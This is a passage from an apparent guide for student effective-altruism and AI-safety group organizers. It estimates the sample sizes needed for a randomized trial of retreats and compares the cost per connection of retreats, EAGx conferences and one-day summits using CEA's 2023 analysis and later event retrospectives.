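Here p₁ is the share who change direction without the retreat and p₂ is the share who do so with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck, and the part after the division sign is the square of the difference that the trial is looking for. For a rise from 5% to 10%:

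n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

The trial needs about 430 people who are offered a place and another 430 who aren't. With 15 people at each retreat, that means running 29 retreats. If the organizers expect half as large a difference between the two groups, they need roughly four times as many people.

| Share who change direction without a retreat | Share with a retreat | People needed in each group | Retreats of 15 |
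|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | About 1,470 | 98 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 | 29 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 | 10 |

These figures assume that everyone offered a place attends and that everyone in both groups answers the final survey. If a fifth of the people offered a place don't attend, and they change direction at the usual rate of 5%, the share in the group offered a retreat falls from 10% to 9%. The trial then needs about 635 people in each group. If a fifth of the people in each group also don't answer the survey, it needs nearly 800 in each. Following up with people who haven't answered costs much less than running more retreats.

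The same chance events also affect everyone at a retreat. If a brilliant guest inspires five students, those five count as one piece of evidence about retreats, not five. Even a slight tendency for attendees of the same retreat to have similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.02) would raise the required sample size from the original 430 to about 510.

CFAR had the same difficulty with its workshops. Dan from CFAR, presumably Dan Keys, explained that it mostly analyzed its surveys in large batches because a single workshop had too few people to separate a real effect from noise. A commenter on *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* suggested a similar approach for retreats paid for by Group Support Funding, which would admit people at random and pool the results across many retreats. The post's author liked the idea of measuring more rigorously but doubted that there would be enough people.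 The commenter agreed but replied that suggestive evidence might still be better than none.

Kairos is probably in the best position to try this, because its workshops have had plenty of strong applicants. At the pace it planned for the second half of 2026, it would fill 430 places in about 15 months, and the last answers would come in 18 months later. The events would happen anyway, so most of the extra cost would be for surveys. Paying all 860 people $50 for each of two follow-ups would cost $86,000, a small fraction of the $50 million Kairos has raised.

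The main risk is that AI and the job market will have changed so much by the time the results arrive that few people will care how well a workshop worked in 2026. Using the six-month answers would help, as would asking students to estimate their chances of working in AI safety instead of recording only whether they changed direction. If those estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, a trial could detect an average gain of 10 points with about 100 people per group. Adjusting for each student's estimate at the start might reduce that to 50 per group, in which case four retreats would be enough. However, a persuasive weekend can change students' estimates more easily than their careers.

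A few student groups could also run a smaller trial together. Suppose that across five retreats they offered places to 75 people and compared them with 75 others, and that 10% of those offered a place changed direction, against 5% of the rest. The plausible effect would range from about 3 points worse to 13 points better. The groups still wouldn't know whether retreats help, but they would have evidence against telling funders that a retreat changes the careers of one student in five.

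## Choosing between a retreat and a larger event

A trial would take three years, so organizers have to plan next semester without its results. They could run another retreat, hold a one-day event for more people, or help members attend someone else's conference. The only detailed comparison of EA retreats with conferences seems to be one the Centre for Effective Altruism used when it stopped funding small community events in 2023.

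### The 2023 comparison

In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023), Ollie, who ran the grant programme, compared five EAGx conferences with seven retreats, all held in the second half of 2022. He surveyed attendees three to eight months after the events and got about 500 replies.

Ollie measured three outcomes. The first was the number of new connections, meaning people an attendee now felt comfortable asking for a favor, including those they already knew but hadn't felt able to ask before. He averaged the number attendees gave at the end of the event with the number they gave months later. The second outcome was the number of connections that might speed up someone's path to useful work, for example by leading to a job. For the third, he scored each person's written answer about the event's value to them.

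| What the attendee reported | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project on a problem EA prioritizes | 50 |
| Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA-aligned organization | 20 |
| Shifting their focus to a problem EA prioritizes | 10 |
| Meeting someone they intend to work with on an EA project | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or problem more seriously | 1 |

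Meeting "a like-minded EA" scored nothing. Ollie lowered a score if the attendee thought the same thing might have happened without the event.

He then made a second counterfactual adjustment, for events that would have gone ahead without the Centre's money. After asking organizers what they would have done without it, he estimated that 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have existed anyway, leaving roughly 84% and 65% attributable to the Centre.

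The costs included grants, staff time and organizers' time:

Conferences: $3.14 million ÷ 3,568 attendees ≈ $880 per person

Retreats: $203,000 ÷ 129 attendees ≈ $1,573 per person

People made about the same number of connections at both, 7.1 on average at conferences and 6.8 at retreats. After adjusting each event separately, Ollie credited the Centre with 20,667 added connections at conferences and 655 at retreats:

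Conferences: $3.14 million ÷ 20,667 ≈ $152 per added connection

Retreats: $203,000 ÷ 655 ≈ $310 per added connection

The other two outcomes also favored conferences.

| Cost of one more | Conferences | Retreats | Retreat cost ÷ conference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Connection that might speed up someone's path | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
| Point for a valuable outcome | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

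Ollie concluded that the conferences were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as the retreats, with a best guess of 1.8. The best guess nearly matches the ratio of the costs per person, because attendees got about as much out of either kind of event. This was surprising because Ollie had previously claimed that retreats led to deeper or more useful connections.

He was about 75% confident that conferences were better value, and thought the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.

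### Testing the result

None of the seven retreats was an ordinary student group weekend. Five were for people who run groups, including organizers from across Africa and Asia. The other two were a French event on existential risk and a policy summit on wild animal welfare. Some attendees needed travel grants, but few members of a campus group would need one to reach a house an hour away. The benefits may also have differed. If a group leader learns something that helps 30 members back home, a survey of the retreat's attendees won't capture most of that benefit.

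Costs were also high in 2022. A commenter from EA Netherlands called the retreats "extraordinarily expensive". The most expensive of its own first three cost €260 per person, excluding staff time. Attendees at the Dutch retreats made only 4.6 connections each on average, but even at €260 per person, that would be about €57 per connection. Ollie's conferences cost about $124 per connection and his retreats about $231, before any adjustment for other funders.

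The adjustment for other funders makes sense for the Centre, which wants to know what its own money adds. It makes less sense for a student group, since a retreat is just as good for the students whether or not another funder would have paid for it. Treating all the events as equally likely to go ahead lowers Ollie's best guess from 1.8 to 1.5.

The scores for valuable outcomes depended heavily on a few people. When a commenter asked how much the scale mattered, Ollie capped every score at 5, which changed 18 answers. The cost per point became $1,639 for conferences and $1,724 for retreats, a difference he thought was probably not significant.

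All 18 answers that reported something big came from conference attendees, but so did 90% of all replies, and only about 50 came from retreat attendees. If retreat attendees were just as likely to report something big, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of those 50 would do so. With so few replies, one more retreat attendee with a new job worth 20 points would have cut the retreats' cost per point to roughly $1,330, and two would have put retreats ahead.

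About 40% of retreat attendees answered the survey, compared with about 13% of conference attendees. Ollie applied the average answer to everyone who attended. If people who enjoyed an event are more likely to answer, this probably inflated the conference results more than the retreat results.

It is not entirely clear which conferences he counted. He lists five in-person events, but their attendees averaged 7.8 connections, not 7.1. He also gives an average of 3.7 for EAGxVirtual, an online conference that almost 900 people joined, according to the *Progress Open Thread* (2022), where attendees shared their news. If the 3,568 include those 900, the conferences should have added about 20,300 connections, which is close to the published total. If not, the figure should be about 23,400. He therefore probably included them, in which case the in-person conferences cost about $1,150 per person.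 They would still do better than the retreats on connections, by about 1.8 times instead of 2.

The online event also shows the risk of judging events by money alone. At $50 to $80 per person, Ollie found it by far the most cost-effective, though people got about half as much out of it. A commenter, Jack, had seen an organization hold an online conference for 75 people for $200, but he didn't know anyone who thought the format was good.

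Connections are a debatable measure as well. One commenter had been to about five EA conferences and would no longer ask a favor of anyone they had met there, but they still considered themselves friends with nearly everyone from one retreat a decade earlier. A favor can be anything from a quick introduction to serious help, and the survey counted them all equally. Ollie still trusted this measure most, because people gave about the same number months later as they had on the day. That consistency is better evidence than one person's memory, but it doesn't show how much help anyone would give.

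### Student prices

University groups get about $137 per attendee from Group Support Funding. If their members made as many connections as Ollie's retreat attendees did (6.8 each), each connection would cost about $20, compared with $124 at his conferences. A student retreat would have to produce only slightly more than one new connection per person to match a 2022 conference's cost per connection.

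But $20 is only a lower bound, because Ollie's figures included organizers' time and the $137 doesn't. Including the first Midwestern team's time, worth roughly $2,600, would add $175 for each of the 15 students and bring the cost to $312 per student.

Friends on a group retreat also make fewer new connections than strangers do, because a student who would already ask most of the group for help has few people left to add. If each attendee adds two, the cost is $156 per connection, more than at the 2022 conferences. This count leaves out existing friendships that become much closer, which is what student retreats do best.

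Conferences have become cheaper too. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* reports that in-person EAGx conferences cost about $580 per attendee in 2024, after ticket income, down from $845 the year before. Attendees made about nine connections each, or one for every $64. To match that, the $312 retreat would need to produce about five connections per person, slightly more than attendees made at the Dutch retreats.

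Students may give up less than professionals by spending a weekend at an event. Farestvedt points out that some conference attendees would otherwise have been doing useful work, while most students would have studied or taken the weekend off.

### The argument over one-day summits

In December 2025, *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* used Ollie's result to argue that groups should usually hold one-day summits instead. Its author loves retreats and has organized many. But retreats typically take only about 20 people, usually at a funder's expense, and the author would rather have two to five times as many people at a one-day event for a similar cost.

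Part of the author's argument is that only a couple of people in a typical local group are committed and skilled enough to move into a job where they could do a lot of good. Few groups are big enough to choose only those people, and it's awkward to turn members away from a community event. Deeper friendships matter only if they help someone into such a job, and the author had seen no success story from a retreat that a larger event couldn't also have produced.

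That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a conference that could have introduced someone to their future employer might not have done so. The author also exempts retreats that attendees organize and pay for themselves, and international ones for exceptionally talented young people.

Several people objected that Ollie's retreats had cost about $1,500 per person, far more than ordinary retreats. The author replied that conferences and summits had become cheaper too, and said they would be surprised if a subsidized weekend retreat could cost as little per connection as a local one-day event.

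Another commenter thought that retreats and conferences might work better together than separately. For example, a student who has just finished an intro fellowship and feels like an impostor might learn about jobs at a conference but not dare speak to anyone senior. After a retreat, the same student might have friends who encourage them but still not have met anyone who could hire them. Neither event alone would change what the student does, but after attending both, they may apply for something. If this is common, scoring each event by itself will undervalue both.

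The author thought there were cheaper ways to help that student, and that most communities could afford both events only if they held them a year apart, by which time the momentum would be gone. The commenter relied on about five anecdotes. Comparing students who attended both events with those who attended only a conference would be a start, though keener students probably go to more events anyway.

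Both kinds of event may also change little. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) found no changes in behavior or attitudes after six months. If so, similar outcomes per person are a weaker reason to choose a conference.

Ollie accepted that his sample had included some very expensive retreats, but pointed out that conferences could be cheaper too. He still thought people often got about as much from larger events as from retreats. In his view, organizers who want to help many people they don't know well find careers in EA or AI safety should usually run a larger event. Retreats suit a smaller group whose needs and goals the organizers know well, such as committed members who want to study a subject in depth.

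That description fits a student group's retreat fairly well, so his later view supports student retreats more than his 2023 result seemed to.

### What one-day events have cost

The Centre announced its summits in January 2025, in *Announcing EA Summits*, after pilots in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that the number of summits rose from three in 2024 to nine in 2025 and attendees from 409 to 1,095, while the cost per attendance stayed the same. Readers can now use published figures to check the claim that summits are cheaper than retreats.

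| Event | Attendees | Cost per person | Connections per person | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA North, England, 2025, one day | 35 | £50 | 4.6 | £11 |
| Santiago summit, 2025, one day | 87 | $195 | 4.7 | $42 |
| New Zealand summit, 2025, one day | 70 | $109, without organizers' pay | Not published | |
| Paris summit, 2025, one day | 217 | About €185 | Not published | |
| EA Finland retreat, 2024, three days | 32 | €134 | 5.2 | €26 |
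| EAGxAmsterdam, 2025 | 517 | €387 | 10 | €39 |

EA North was the cheapest. Its organizer describes it in *12x more cost-effective than EAG* (2025), where EAG stands for EA Global. She had no event management training and spent about 30 hours on it, at £20 an hour, alongside a full-time job. The event was smaller than an official summit. She suggests saving even more by using a pub's function room or not providing food.

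The Finnish figures come from a comment on the same post, which puts the retreat's cost at €14.60 per connection, in the same range as EA North. That figure leaves out the part of the cost covered by attendees' fees. With fees included, the cost is about €26 per connection, roughly twice EA North's. A funder may care only about the lower figure, but students who pay a fee will probably care about both.

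Official summits have cost considerably more than EA North. Sargent calculated that unexpected no-shows in Santiago raised the cost from about $154 to $194 per person, because the team had already paid for food and furniture. The New Zealand organizers got their venue free from a medical school, and *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective* gives a cost of about $80 per person, excluding travel subsidies and organizers' pay.

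The 2025 summit in Paris is the strongest counterexample to the argument against retreats. EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris Retrospective* reports that fees of €3,978 covered 9.9% of the expenses, which implies a total of about €40,000, or €185 for each of the 217 participants. The French retreat that year cost less, at €156 a head, although the summit lasted only one day and was held in central Paris. The summit's total also leaves out some of the roughly 478 hours of paid work on it, which EA France's ordinary budget covered.

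The Paris team wanted to introduce people to EA more than to help them network, so new connections would have been the wrong measure of the event's success. But the team found only small increases in people joining its online chat, courses and social events, and called the results slightly disappointing so far. Fewer than 4% of participants described themselves as students, so a campus event might have different results.

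*EAGxAmsterdam 2025* shows how well a larger event can do. The event cost about twice as much per person as Santiago or Paris, but attendees made twice as many connections as in Santiago. However, the total cost was about €200,000, which almost no student group could afford.

### How to decide

A student group can organise a weekend away, hold a one-day event or send members to a conference run by someone else. The last option takes the least work, so it makes sense to check the conference calendar first. Li and colleagues report that the Centre encourages the groups it mentors to hold evenings where members apply to conferences together.

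The choice also depends on how many people might come. A summit with 60 attendees needs about 92 registrations at Santiago's dropout rate, or 69 at New Zealand's. A group that can't reach those numbers could still hold a one-day event for 35 people, or organize an event with other universities.

The choice also depends on what organizers want each person to leave with. A day is enough to hear about a subject and meet a few people who care about it. Writing a career plan, getting comments on it and revising it take longer, as does building enough trust to admit that the plan is frightening. Organizers probably don't need a retreat if they can't name anything that requires a second day.

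The final comparison is cost, which should include organizers' hours and likely no-shows for both events. The earlier sample budget for a 20-student retreat came to $2,970, or $148.50 each. EA North cost about $69 a person, so the same money would pay for 43 people at a similar one-day event. The retreat therefore has to be worth a little more than twice as much to each student. Judging by the Finnish and English figures, it almost certainly isn't if the aim is to meet new people. It could easily be worth that much for a committee handover, because most of the 23 additional people at the larger event wouldn't need one.

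A group that gives up a retreat can't always spend the money on a summit. The Centre's groups fund pays for retreats and its events team supports summits, so an EA group has to apply separately for a summit. An AI safety group may have to look for a partner. In a comment on *How cause area specific conferences can strengthen the EA community*, a co-organizer of Zurich AI Safety Day describes a one-day conference that a local group held with BlueDot Impact.

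| The group's situation | Best first choice | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 12 members, who all know each other | Join another university's retreat | A task only they can do, such as a handover |
| 15 to 40 people who share a need the organizers know well | Retreat | A cost far above $150 each, or nobody with time to run it |
| 60 or more curious people in one city, mostly strangers | One-day summit | Most of them would need a hotel |
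| Two or three members ready to look for jobs | Send them to a conference | They are too nervous to approach anyone there |
| Less than about $1,000 to spend | A day in a free campus room | Someone lends the group a house |

Travel can make a retreat better value than a summit. One commenter on *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* pointed out that people from out of town often need two hotel nights for a one-day conference. They pay for these themselves, so the cost doesn't appear in the organizers' budget. A retreat could charge them the same amount and provide lodging.

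A group that can afford both should probably hold the retreat first, so that nervous students go to the conference with friends and a list of people to meet. Leaving several weeks between the two seems wise, given how tired the Bath students were of one-on-ones. EA France held a national retreat six weeks after its summit and still got slightly fewer applications than usual.

The imagined AI safety group should still choose the retreat. Its organizers know the 14 students and what they are missing, and four guests can read 14 plans in a weekend. If the group instead had 100 new people on its mailing list and didn't know what they wanted, it should hold a one-day event and ask them.
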